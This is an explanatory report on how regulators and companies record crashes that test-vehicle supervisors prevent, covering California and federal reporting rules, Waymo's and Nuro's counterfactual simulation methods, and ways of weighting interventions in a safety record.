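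The new rule also requires companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likely outcomes". In the example of the two companies, the second could no longer omit failures that were harmless in its simulations. But the report has no field for the predicted outcome, so a failure on an empty road counts the same as one just behind a stopped truck.

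The California DMV's main reason for the change is that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The agency says the industry was united against expanding the reports. It accepted companies' arguments that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially when a test driver is on board, and that other measures relate more closely to safety.

The companies were right that routine switch-offs reveal little about safety, but the old rule, as written, did not cover them. Their point supports enforcing the rule properly or stating more precisely when safety requires a takeover. The DMV instead kept the reporting trigger for failures and dropped the one for safety, which covered a supervisor who prevents a crash when nothing in the car is broken.

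### Does a misjudgment count?

Suppose the hardware and software in the car approaching the stopped truck are working as designed. The sensors detect the truck and the software classifies it correctly, but the software wrongly predicts that the truck is about to pull away. The car keeps its speed, and the test driver brakes.

The company arguably must report this, because the definition's list of failures is open-ended and a car that drives toward a stopped truck is not performing reliably. The causes a company can choose from include software issues and the actions of other road users, so the rule isn't limited to broken hardware.

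The case against counting the truck is probably stronger. A malfunction ordinarily means a departure from how something is supposed to work, and "on a sustained basis" suggests a lasting condition rather than one bad prediction. The California DMV also says that a test driver's takeover doesn't count unless it responds to a system failure, and that it wants data on "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". A company that prefers to report less can easily read this as excluding the truck, and many companies probably will unless the DMV says otherwise.

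On that reading, whether the company reports a takeover depends on what caused the mistake. The company reports it if a failed camera hides the truck, but not if the camera works and the software misjudges what the camera shows. Yet the misjudgment may be the worse sign for driverless operation, because a mechanic can replace a camera, while every car in the fleet may make the same software error.

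The test driver can't tell whether an intervention has to be reported either. Someone who brakes for a truck doesn't know at that moment whether a component has failed or the software has made a mistake. The company has to investigate afterwards, and its conclusion determines whether there is anything to report.

The omission matters for permits as well as statistics. To change the terms of its driverless permit, for example to drive in new conditions, a company has to submit its system failures from the previous year, along with its crash reports and hard-braking events. The DMV could therefore approve an expansion without seeing the misjudgments that test drivers corrected.

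Such an event might still reach the DMV another way, but only if someone witnesses it. The DMV can demand information about an incident after a credible report from the public or a post on a publicly accessible platform, so a bystander's video of the near miss could be enough. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. Such a notice could cover a car that ran a red light before its test driver intervened.

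### Hard braking and stranded cars

California also added two kinds of report. The first covers hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A company must report when the system brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph).

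The company must report the type of object the system was braking for, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing. A car 20 meters from a truck and closing at 10 meters per second will hit it in two seconds unless something changes. With thousands of such entries, an analyst could learn a lot about how late a system tends to react.

But the rule covers only braking by the system. Hard braking is recorded if the automated car detects the truck late and brakes itself, but not if the car never detects the truck and the test driver brakes. The record therefore leaves out crashes that the driver prevented by braking. The rule's minimum speed also excludes many city streets. California DMV says it raised that threshold because reports of harmless braking could mislead the public, and because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. That makes sense for cars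 that brake for no reason and get hit from behind, but it doesn't help find cars that failed to brake.

The second new report covers immobilizations, in which a vehicle with no test driver stops in a travel lane and a person has to move it. Companies must report how long it was stopped and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking emergency vehicles. Oddly, a driverless car goes on the record if it stops safely behind the delivery truck, cannot get around it, and needs someone to come and drive it away, while a supervised car that would have hit the truck without human intervention probably does not.

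### The federal crash order

Federal reporting has never covered prevented crashes. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and applies to a list of named manufacturers and operators. It requires reports only of crashes, which it defines as physical impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

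How serious the crash has to be depends on the type of automation. For both driver assistance and automated driving systems, the company has five days to report a crash in which:

- somebody died or went to a hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- or an airbag deployed.

For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if any vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of vehicles with these systems monthly if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. If they expect less damage, they must report the crash only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

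If the supervisor stops the car an inch short of a truck, there is no federal report, whether it is a company's Level 4 test car or an owner's car using driver assistance. If the supervisor brakes a little late and the car scratches the truck's bumper, the company must report it because its car struck another vehicle. The same contact involving the owner's car does not have to be reported unless an airbag fires or somebody gets hurt.

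A supervisor's successful stop can still lead to a federal report, because a vehicle counts as involved in a crash if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision, even if the vehicle touched nothing. If the supervisor's hard stop makes a following driver swerve into a third car, that collision may be reportable. The record would then include the crash the stop caused but not the one it prevented.

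The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA asked the White House budget office for permission to collect the data for three more years. NHTSA estimates that the 2025 changes, together with companies' growing experience, cut the annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Some of that reduction came from dropping minor crashes, because the previous version required a report of every crash involving an automated driving system.

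California now requires testing companies to send it the same crash reports, and will keep the June 2025 requirements in force even if NHTSA withdraws its order. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the state and federal duties overlap. The overlap covers only collisions, because companies have no federal duty to report prevented crashes.

Data storage rules have the same gap. California makes companies certify that their test vehicles save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in automated mode, and keep the data for three years. This requirement applies only after a collision, so a company that deletes the recording of a prevented crash may not be breaking any rule. NHTSA can still investigate events that were not crashes, and states in its order that it may open defect investigations on that basis, but it must first learn that the events happened.

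### What the federal data say about takeovers

Because of the 30-second window, the federal data include an intervention only if a crash followed. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. All involved automated driving systems, so the figures exclude owners using driver assistance. For the 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles, the analysts recorded whether a safety driver was aboard and whether that person had deliberately switched the system off before impact.

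| | 2021 (from July) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 65 | 148 | 295 | 495 | 434 |
| Nobody supervising on board | 5% | 14% | 70% | 84% | 89% |
| Supervisor had deliberately disengaged | 28% | 13% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Same, as a share of crashes with a supervisor on board (approximate) | 29% | 15% | 21% | 25% | 30% |

The share of crashes that followed a deliberate disengagement fell from 28% to 3%, but among crashes with a supervisor on board, it was about the same at the end as at the start (last row, calculated from the other rows in the analysis). By 2023, driverless cars accounted for most of the crashes, and they have nobody on board to disengage the system. The overall fall therefore doesn't show that supervisors had learned to leave the system alone or had less need to intervene.

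Over the whole period, roughly 90 light-vehicle crashes followed a deliberate disengagement. The supervisor tried and failed to prevent some of these crashes and caused others, and in the rest the takeover made no difference. In one, a test car had stopped in a parking lot because another vehicle was backing toward it. The operator sensibly took over and reversed out of the way, but the other driver kept coming and hit the front of the test car.

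In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in 1 of 30 crashes when the system was engaged with a supervisor on board, and in 8 of 24 when the supervisor had deliberately disengaged it. Driverless cars hit the other vehicle in 8 of 242, about the same rate as supervised cars with the system engaged.

A gap between 1 in 30 and 8 in 24 is unlikely to be pure chance, even with numbers this small. But the data can't show that supervisors are dangerous when they grab the wheel, because the data include only the interventions that ended in a crash.

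In a hypothetical 100 cases, an automated car starts drifting into the vehicle beside it and its supervisor takes over. The supervisors prevent 92 collisions and are too late to prevent the other eight. The federal database would receive reports of only the eight sideswipes, in each of which the automated car struck the other vehicle after a deliberate disengagement. An analyst with only those reports might blame the supervisors for eight crashes without knowing that they had prevented 92 others.

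Supervisors also take over when they see trouble, so the crashes that follow a takeover are not a fair sample of driving. If the system starts to move into an occupied lane, the supervisor may take control just before the automated car hits the vehicle in that lane, and the system's mistake is then recorded under human control. But when another driver sideswipes a stationary automated car, the supervisor often has no reason to take over, so the crash counts as one in which the system was engaged and the other vehicle hit the automated car.

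This evidence does not rule out mistakes by the supervisors. A person who swerves away from one vehicle can hit another, as seems to have happened with the motorcyclist in Mountain View. Such mistakes would likely cause sideswipes, and some of the eight may be of that kind. Finding out would require simulating each crash without the takeover. Estimating how often takeovers are harmful in general would also require data on the takeovers that ended well. The NHTSA presentation describes its figures as descriptive and makes no safety claims.

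The crashes into things ahead of the car are more like the delivery truck event. Supervisors had deliberately disengaged the system before 10 of these crashes, and in 4 of those 10 the car hit a parked vehicle. When a supervisor was on board and the system was still engaged, the car hit a parked vehicle in 3 of 21. The delivery truck event might look like those 4 crashes if the supervisor acted too late.

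The data also have more ordinary weaknesses. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the reports. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, from the federal crash investigator NTSB, criticizes the continued lack of a federal requirement to record standard data from driver assistance systems, which makes NHTSA's database less useful for revealing crashes that involve them.

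### Rules outside the United States

European rules rely more on manufacturers' reports to the authorities that approve their vehicles, and less on public databases. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety-critical occurrences. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles defines "occurrence" broadly enough to include some events without a collision. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorized vehicles perform and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, but leaves much of the detail about what companies must share to later regulations. These duties could bring prevented crashes to a regulator's attention, but would not by themselves produce a public count.

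### Which American rules would record the stopped truck?

The table applies the American rules to two versions of the event. In the first, the supervisor stops the car in time. In the second, the supervisor brakes late and the car scratches the truck's bumper, but nobody is injured, no airbag deploys and no vehicle is towed. The California rows are for a test driver in a Level 3 to 5 vehicle on a public road, because California's testing rules don't apply to an owner using driver assistance.

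| Rule | Car stops in time | Car scratches the bumper |
|---|---|---|
| California disengagement report (until 2026) | Yes, if the company accepted that safety required the takeover | Yes, on the same condition |
| California system-failure report (new) | Only if the company finds a malfunction; probably not for a misjudgment | Same |
| California hard-braking report (new) | No, because the human braked | No, for the same reason |
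| California immobilization report (new) | No, because a test driver was on board | No, for the same reason |
| Federal order, automated driving system | No, because there was no impact | Yes, in a monthly report, with a copy to California if it happened there |
| Federal order, driver assistance | No, because there was no impact | No, because the crash was too minor |

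## How can anyone tell whether the crash would have happened?

Official records miss most prevented crashes, so the available estimates come mainly from companies that replay their own takeovers in a simulator. Google was early to do this. Between September 2014 and November 2015, its cars drove 424,331 miles on public roads in automated mode, and the company reported 341 disengagements, as California required. In 272 of them, the car detected a fault and signaled the test driver to take over. In the other 69, the test driver took over for safety reasons. *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016) reports that Google simulated those 69 events without the driver's intervention, and 13 ended in contact.

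Google held its own car responsible for 10 of the 13, two of which involved traffic cones, and blamed other drivers for the other three. Its cars were not at fault in any real accident over the same period, so anyone judging the software by its crashes would have missed all ten failures.

Eight of the 13 predicted contacts came from roughly the first 54,000 miles, and the other five came from the 370,000 miles driven in 2015. The rate fell from about one per 6,800 miles to one per 74,000. Chris Urmson, who directed the project, expected it to keep falling, but warned that it might rise when the cars moved to busier streets or worse weather. The 13 leave out the 272 faults. A car with nobody on board has to cope with a fault by itself, and we can't tell from Google's count how often it would have hit something while doing so.

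### Restarting the software

Google's project, by then called Waymo, published a fuller version of the method in 2020. Schwall and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Engineers load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with its sensor data, and start the driving software from that point.
2. The software drives a simulated car for a few seconds, which gives the path the real car would probably have taken.
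3. The simulator checks whether that path overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user at the same moment.
4. If it does, and the other person would probably have reacted to the car, a model of human behavior replaces the recorded path, and the simulator checks again.
5. If there is still a contact, analysts grade its severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

The fourth step is there because the recording shows how people behaved around a car that a human was driving. In the paper's example, a Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through the back of the simulated one, although a real driver would almost certainly have slowed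 down too.

Waymo therefore substitutes a model of a driver who notices the car ahead slowing, takes some time to respond, and then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo has separate models for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different kinds of surprise, such as a car braking ahead or someone coming out from behind an obstruction.

Because the method applies the modeled human only after an overlap, this step can remove contacts from the count but can't add any. Suppose an operator brakes hard, and the noise startles a pedestrian into jumping back onto the curb. In the replay, the pedestrian still jumps back, although nothing startled them, and the simulated car passes through an empty lane, so the method would classify the intervention as needless. Such cases are probably rare, but they all make the software look better than it is.

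### What the Phoenix operators prevented

Waymo's Phoenix figures combine 20 actual contacts with 27 predicted by this method. Counting the two softened contacts as simulated changes the split to 18 actual and 29 simulated. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023), which returns to these data, gives only the regrouped figures. The data suggest that operators prevented 57% of contacts (27 of 47) if only fully avoided contacts count. Leaving out the one contact that happened with no operator in the car raises this to 59% (27 of 46). The regrouped figures give 62% (29 of 47), but that share includes the two events in which the car did touch something.

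The mix of crashes is more informative than the total.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, typically at an intersection | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

In the actual contacts, Waymo's cars mostly got hit from behind, as happened in all 14 rear-end contacts. The simulations show a second problem, angled crashes, which almost never appeared among the actual contacts because the operators had prevented them. In ten of the 14 simulated angled crashes, another vehicle failed to yield. In the other four, a car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its signal on.

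The simulated contacts also tended to be more serious than the actual ones. Analysts gave 13 of the 29 simulated contacts at least a 10% chance of causing an injury, compared with 4 of the 18 actual ones. They didn't expect any contact in either group to cause severe injuries.

Small errors matter a great deal when a simulator rules out a crash in more than 99.9% of at least 29,000 disengagements. If it wrongly ruled out a crash in one of every thousand, it would miss about 29 crashes and report only half the true number. Those errors would all be among the few disengagements that were dangerous, so the method needs to be very accurate in the cases that are hardest to simulate.

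### The counterfactual as a probability

Waymo's replay returns a yes or a no, but the evidence usually supports only a probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard formal treatment of such questions. For a supervised car, the quantity is:

P(crash if the supervisor had not acted | the supervisor acted, no crash followed, and everything else the logs show)

The condition after the bar makes this different from an ordinary crash rate. The crash rate over all the moments when supervisors did nothing would be far too low, because supervisors mostly do nothing when the road is clear.

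Working out the probability that the crash would have happened takes three steps. The first is to use the evidence to update beliefs about the background conditions, the second is to change the action while keeping those conditions fixed, and the third is to work out the result. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with a commuter stuck in traffic who wonders whether another route would have been better. The jam is evidence that traffic was bad everywhere that morning, so the other route would probably have been slow too.

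In *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Davis, Hourdos and Xiong apply Pearl's approach to crashes. In their model, the background conditions include speeds, distances and reaction times, and the evasive action is how hard a driver brakes. Unless no amount of braking would be enough, each set of conditions has a minimum level of braking that prevents a crash, which may be zero. An event is a "close encounter" if there was no crash but the next weaker level of braking would have led to one.

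They tried this on five pairs of cars that braked without colliding on Interstate 94 in Minnesota. In the tightest case, the following driver braked at 17.3 feet per second squared and needed at least 17.1 to avoid a collision. They then calculated the probability of a crash if each following driver had braked like the people in a set of surprise-braking tests. It was 13.8% for the tightest case, 0.4% for the next and zero for the other three.

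So the tightest event was within about 1% of a crash, because there would have been one if the same driver had braked slightly less. But the chance of a crash was only 14%, because most drivers in the tests braked harder than the situation required.

Whether a human prevented a crash in a supervised car depends on what the software would have done without the human. Since a 1977 workshop in Oslo, researchers have used a definition of a traffic conflict as a situation where there is a risk of collision if everyone's movements "remain unchanged". That definition doesn't work here because an automated car heading for a truck may be about to brake. Researchers who assumed that its movement would not change would count too many prevented crashes.

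*New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) shows why crash statistics alone can't settle the matter. It sorts cases by what would happen with and without an evasive action:

- **safe:** no crash either way;
- **normal:** a crash only without the action;
- **doomed:** a crash either way;
- **incompetent:** a crash only with the action.

When a human intervenes in a supervised car, the case is "safe" if the car would not have crashed anyway and "normal" if the intervention prevented a crash. These two cases look alike because neither ends in a crash. In an "incompetent" case, the intervention causes a crash that the car would have avoided. The Mountain View motorcycle collision is an example, if Waymo's account is right.

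Even a perfect experiment would leave some doubt. Suppose 1,000 similar hazards lead to 100 crashes when the software is alone, and another 1,000 lead to 10 when supervisors are present. The supervisors prevented 90 crashes if they caused none of the remaining ten, and up to 100 if they caused some or all of them. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, but the experiment can't show which stops prevented a crash. Identifying those stops requires a model of how each event would have unfolded without the stop.

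### The stopped truck in numbers

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph) and is 40 meters from the stopped truck when the supervisor brakes. If it can slow at 8 meters per second squared, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop, which leaves 15 meters to spare. The car would cover those 15 meters in 0.75 seconds, so without the supervisor, the system would have had to start braking within that time to avoid the truck.

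If it started later, the impact speed follows from the distance left for braking:

impact speed² = 20² − 2 × 8 × (40 − 20 × delay)

| Delay before the system brakes | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.75 seconds or less | no collision |
| 1 second | 8.9 m/s (20 mph) |
| 1.25 seconds | 12.6 m/s (28 mph) |
| 1.5 seconds | 15.5 m/s (35 mph) |
| 2 seconds or more | 20 m/s (45 mph) |

A half-second delay is the difference between a clean stop and a collision at 28 mph. If there is a 30% chance that the system would have taken longer than 0.75 seconds to respond, the chance of a crash would also have been 30%.

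That 30% may be an average over two very different situations. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the software had detected the truck, in which case it would brake too late one time in eight, and a 20% chance that it had not, in which case the vehicle would certainly have crashed. The total is 10% plus 20%, or 30%. Investigators can check the log to find out which situation applied. If the software had detected the truck, the probability of a crash falls to 12.5%, and if it had not, the probability rises to 100%. Using the log to update the probability is Pearl's first step, and an estimate made without it isn't very useful.

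A company with the same software and the original sensor data can do better still by rerunning the event and measuring the delay. This is about the easiest case there is, because the truck is parked and nobody else's reaction has to be modeled. The main remaining doubts are the computer's timing and the tires' grip. On a wet road that allows braking at only 6 meters per second squared, the car needs 33 meters to stop, and the margin shrinks from 0.75 seconds to 0.33. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo brakes real cars on a closed course to check that simulated cars brake the same way.

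A cautious supervisor makes the question harder to answer. If the supervisor had braked 60 meters from the truck, the system would still have had 1.75 seconds to react. There would be much less evidence that it was going to fail, and the simulation would have to run for longer. The timing of the braking does not affect what the system would have done on its own.

### Predicting from similar events

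Some engineers have proposed using past driving to estimate the risk instead of rerunning the software for every takeover. The patent application *Safety Measurement for a Counterfactual Risk in Autonomous Vehicle Driving* (2023) describes one such system, which projects the car and everything around it a few seconds forward from the takeover, assuming each continues on its own path. It then computes features of the projected scene, such as speeds, distances, the type of object, the time to collision and how hard each party would have to brake. A machine-learning model turns these features into a score between 0 and 1.

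For the stopped truck, the time to collision is two seconds, and the car would have to brake at 5 meters per second squared over the full 40 meters. The model uses past driving to estimate how often similar scenes led to a "safety-critical event" (the application's term). In one version it is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

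Training sets the weights. Each stretch of past driving has a label *y*, which is 1 if it contained a safety-critical event and 0 if it didn't, and the model assigns it a probability *p*. The training process adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty:

−(y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p))

When an event occurs, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

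The system also lowers the score when the projected collision is a long time or distance after the takeover. The application's reason, that such a collision would have happened regardless of the takeover, is hard to follow. A better reason is that a long projection is unreliable and leaves the software more time to correct itself.

This approach takes much less work than a full replay and gives useful scores after relatively few miles. But the application counts near misses as collisions, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of a crash. A more serious problem is that the training data show what happened when the supervisor left the system alone, and supervisors do that when they think it will handle the situation. A takeover is evidence that the supervisor thought it wouldn't. Two scenes may have the same speeds and distances, but in one the supervisor could see that the car had shown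 no sign of slowing. If the model's features don't capture that difference, the model will underestimate the risk in that scene.

Larger learned models, which predict how a whole traffic scene will develop, may eventually give better estimates of whether a crash would have happened. However, *XMind* (2026) notes that estimating what would have happened if the car had acted differently remains difficult in recent work.

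### How would other people have reacted?

Most takeovers involve someone else who can move, so whether a crash would have happened depends on how that person would have behaved. In its safety methodology, Waymo treats this behavior as critical to determining whether there would have been a collision. Its models of human behavior draw on published research and recordings of real crashes and near misses, but they are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can test them.

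Some of the choices are matters of judgment. Late one night, a Waymo car met a vehicle coming the wrong way in its lane, and the operator took over. In the simulation without the takeover, the Waymo car brakes to a stop and the other vehicle hits it at 29 mph. Analysts counted this collision because they assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. The assumption is reasonable, and it makes Waymo's record worse, but an analyst who assumed an alert driver might have recorded no contact.

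Waymo's published results also rely on a single fixed reaction for each person. Suppose that in each of ten events, a following driver would have had a 30% chance of hitting the car if the human had not taken over, so about three crashes would be expected. A replay would count none if the modeled driver always braked in time, but might count all ten if that driver were slightly slower. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated crashes might not have happened, that some events they didn't count as crashes might have ended in one if the other person had been distracted, and that using probabilities could be an improvement.

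Engineers at Nuro, another developer of automated vehicles, have built a method of that kind, described in *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025). It simulates each event many times with different reaction times and braking strengths, and weights each result by how common that reaction is. In one example, where a cyclist rides into an intersection in front of a car, the method gives a 20% chance of a collision that injures someone, a 30% chance of one that only damages property and a 50% chance of no collision.

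They also describe how a replay can make the wrong person appear to be at fault. Suppose the automated car has the right of way, but the supervisor takes over and lets another driver go first. In the replay, the software doesn't yield, and the other driver pulls out in front of it for no apparent reason. The simulation records a conflict that the other driver started, although that driver moved only because the supervisor had made room. Nuro finds such scenes useful for testing its software, but they would be misleading in a safety record.

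A simulation that uses an unsuitable model of human driving can produce no crashes at all. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a car following another that brakes. With the standard settings of a widely used driver model, the cars never touched, because the simulated drivers kept very large gaps. The drivers had to vary from timid to aggressive for their behavior to be realistic. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports a similar failure on a larger scale. When its simulated human drivers varied according to a bell curve, they had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, compared with about 70 expected at the real-world rate the paper cites. A distribution with more extreme behavior gave a realistic crash rate.

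Both results suggest that errors in models of human behavior tend to make risk look lower than it is, at least when the models make people too competent. Publishing the model would let others check for this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) publishes a simple model in which each simulated driver has some chance of overlooking nearby vehicles, lights or signs for a while. The researchers adjusted those chances until the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes matched Michigan police data.

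Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023) avoid predicting a reaction by measuring the smallest departure from normal behavior by other road users that could have caused a collision. A takeover with no predicted contact would still look dangerous if a slightly slower reaction by someone else would have led to a collision. This measure would usefully supplement Waymo's figures, which don't distinguish a comfortable miss from a very narrow one.

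### Checks against real crashes

Nobody can observe a crash that a supervisor prevented, so the available tests use ordinary driving, where the outcome is known. Roy-Singh and colleagues took 82 events, 17 collisions and 65 near misses, from a large US study with recording equipment in volunteers' cars. The method, which models people's reactions, predicted 17.15 collisions in total, an error of 1%. A cruder method that assumed nobody would brake predicted 34, so modeling reactions helped.

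The 1% is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the mix of events the researchers chose. The method predicted 12.6 collisions among the 17 events that were collisions, and 4.6 among the 65 that were near-collisions. Errors in both directions are normal for a method based on probabilities, since luck partly determines whether an event ends in a collision. But the two errors cancel only with a particular mix of events. The researchers selected theirs from 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions. If the selected events were typical of the rest, the method would have predicted about 59 collisions in the full set, compared with the actual 33. They may not have been typical, because the researchers picked them to represent a range of human responses.

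In a second test, with dashboard-camera videos, the method predicted 78.7 collisions, but there were 131. The researchers attributed part of the error to the sample, which contained more than three collisions for every near miss. That explanation is plausible, but nobody knows what share of takeovers would have been crashes, so nobody can tell whether a fleet's takeovers resemble the sample in which the method worked or the one in which it predicted 40% too few collisions.

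*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tests whether simulated people behave realistically just before an impact. Reaction times and braking in its simulated crashes match those in real crashes more closely than competing methods do. This makes the simulated humans more believable, but the paper doesn't test whether a particular event would have ended in a crash.

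None of these tests covers takeovers. Nuro excluded its own test fleet because its safety drivers react faster than average and because a takeover prevents the most interesting part of the event from happening. The tests therefore provide some evidence about the human models, but none about how faithfully a replay reproduces the driving software.

### Seconds, software versions and self-assessment

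Waymo simulates only the first few seconds after each takeover, where its models of human behavior are most reliable. This can miss mistakes that take longer to become dangerous, such as turning into a closed lane and meeting oncoming traffic ten seconds later. Waymo also doesn't simulate what happens after the first impact. It defends this with police data showing that 99% of comparable collisions between vehicles, and 95% of fatal ones, either involve a single impact or have no later impact worse than the first.

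The software version used in a replay affects what the result means. Waymo replayed each 2019 takeover with the software that was in the car at the time, so the 29 simulated contacts describe the 2019 system. Using the newest version would have been an unfair test, because engineers had already used the same takeovers to improve it. But anyone deciding whether to remove supervisors needs to know about the current version, and the best evidence for that is a replay of recent takeovers that engineers haven't yet used for improvements.

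Waymo also judges for itself whether a crash would have happened. It published diagrams of its most severe events and short descriptions of the rest, which is more than most of its competitors have done. Outsiders can check whether these accounts make sense, but they can't rerun the simulations without the software, the sensor data and the models of human behavior.

Waymo has a reason to want accurate replays, since it uses them in its own engineering. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company used simulated collisions after takeovers to check that a set of more than 13,000 test scenarios covered the dangers its cars had encountered on the road. A simulator that made the software look safer than it was would have weakened that check. This gives some reassurance about the method, but a company with accurate results can still choose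 which ones to publish.

The most direct test would be to remove the supervisors and count the crashes. Waymo's 47 actual and simulated contacts in Phoenix come to about 7.6 per million miles. Favaro and colleagues report that in its first million miles with no specialist on board, Waymo had 20 contacts, about two and a half times that rate, with no reported injuries. The higher rate doesn't confirm the simulations' predictions, but it also doesn't show that they missed most of the crashes, because the driverless miles mostly came later, with newer software, and by 2023 Waymo's service had spread from Arizona to California. Many of the contacts in both sets were also trivial.

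A trial of the same software with and without supervisors would also test the simulations, if the company first used its supervised driving to predict how often the software would crash unsupervised. Favaro and colleagues note that companies rely on simulation and supervised testing mainly before driverless service begins, and on observed crashes afterwards. The company therefore has to publish its prediction before it removes the supervisors, when the unsupervised crash rate is still unknown.

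## How should an intervention be weighted in a safety record?

Once a company has estimated how likely a crash was without each intervention, it has to decide what those estimates do to its safety record. Suppose a fleet had no crashes in a year and its supervisors intervened 1,000 times. In 960 of those cases the car would have coped by itself. In another 30 there was a 10% chance of a crash, and in the last 10 there was an 80% chance. The fleet's total depends on the counting rule:

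| What the record counts | Total for the year |
|---|---|
| Crashes only | 0 |
| Every intervention | 1,000 |
| Predicted contacts (a crash was more likely than not) | 10 |
| Interventions weighted by the probability of a crash | 11 |
| Crashes and interventions, side by side | 0 crashes, 1,000 interventions |

### What each rule gets right and wrong

A record of crashes alone needs no simulation, and outsiders can check much of it. Richard Young, who wrote a book on the crash rates of prototype automated vehicles, argued that crashes are the only meaningful safety metric in a comment on *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022), a post on Brad Templeton's blog about automated cars. The law firm Fenwick, in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, accepts the value of collision reports but doubts the value of disengagement reports.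 The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, advised developers to track crashes, traffic violations, the space the car keeps around itself, control of the vehicle and reaction time. Interventions aren't on the list as Smart Cities Dive summarizes it.

The table shows the defect of a crash count, which gives the fleet a perfect score for a year in which its software would probably have crashed about 11 times. Still, a crash count is the right measure of whether testing is safe for the public, because the supervisor's braking protects people on the road as much as good software does. *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), a post on Templeton's blog, similarly argues that the state should measure the safety of testing and not the quality of prototypes. But the quality of the prototype matters a great deal once the company wants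 to remove the supervisor.

Counting every intervention also avoids simulation, so the company has no model to tune in its own favor. But people take over for many reasons. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt of the robotaxi developer Cruise said that test drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists. Owners using driver assistance take over often. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers but analyzed only 6,206 after removing unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at something like a red light.

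Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of how people brake behind another vehicle and compared it with what the assisted car did just before each takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted a person would, even after the researchers allowed for how urgent the situation was. An intervention count therefore partly measures how much the software's braking differs from a human's. A system that always stops in time, but brakes later than people like, would have many interventions on its record without being dangerous.

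Waymo's Phoenix paper counted an operator's intervention only if contact was predicted without it. This rule excludes interventions made out of courtesy or routine, and each entry is a specific event that outsiders can discuss. But it also excludes every intervention where the risk of a crash was smaller. In the invented fleet, the 30 interventions that each had a 10% chance of preventing a crash add nothing to the record, though they probably prevented about three crashes.

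Weighting by probability fixes that. An early version appears in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, a post on Templeton's blog that sorts replayed takeovers into six outcomes, from a supervisor's needless worry to a contact that counts according to its severity. The post says a real measurement would need "a complex mix of all these" but gives no formula. Nuro's fractional collisions follow the same principle. The main defect of probability weighting is that the total can depend heavily on small probabilities that nobody can measure well.

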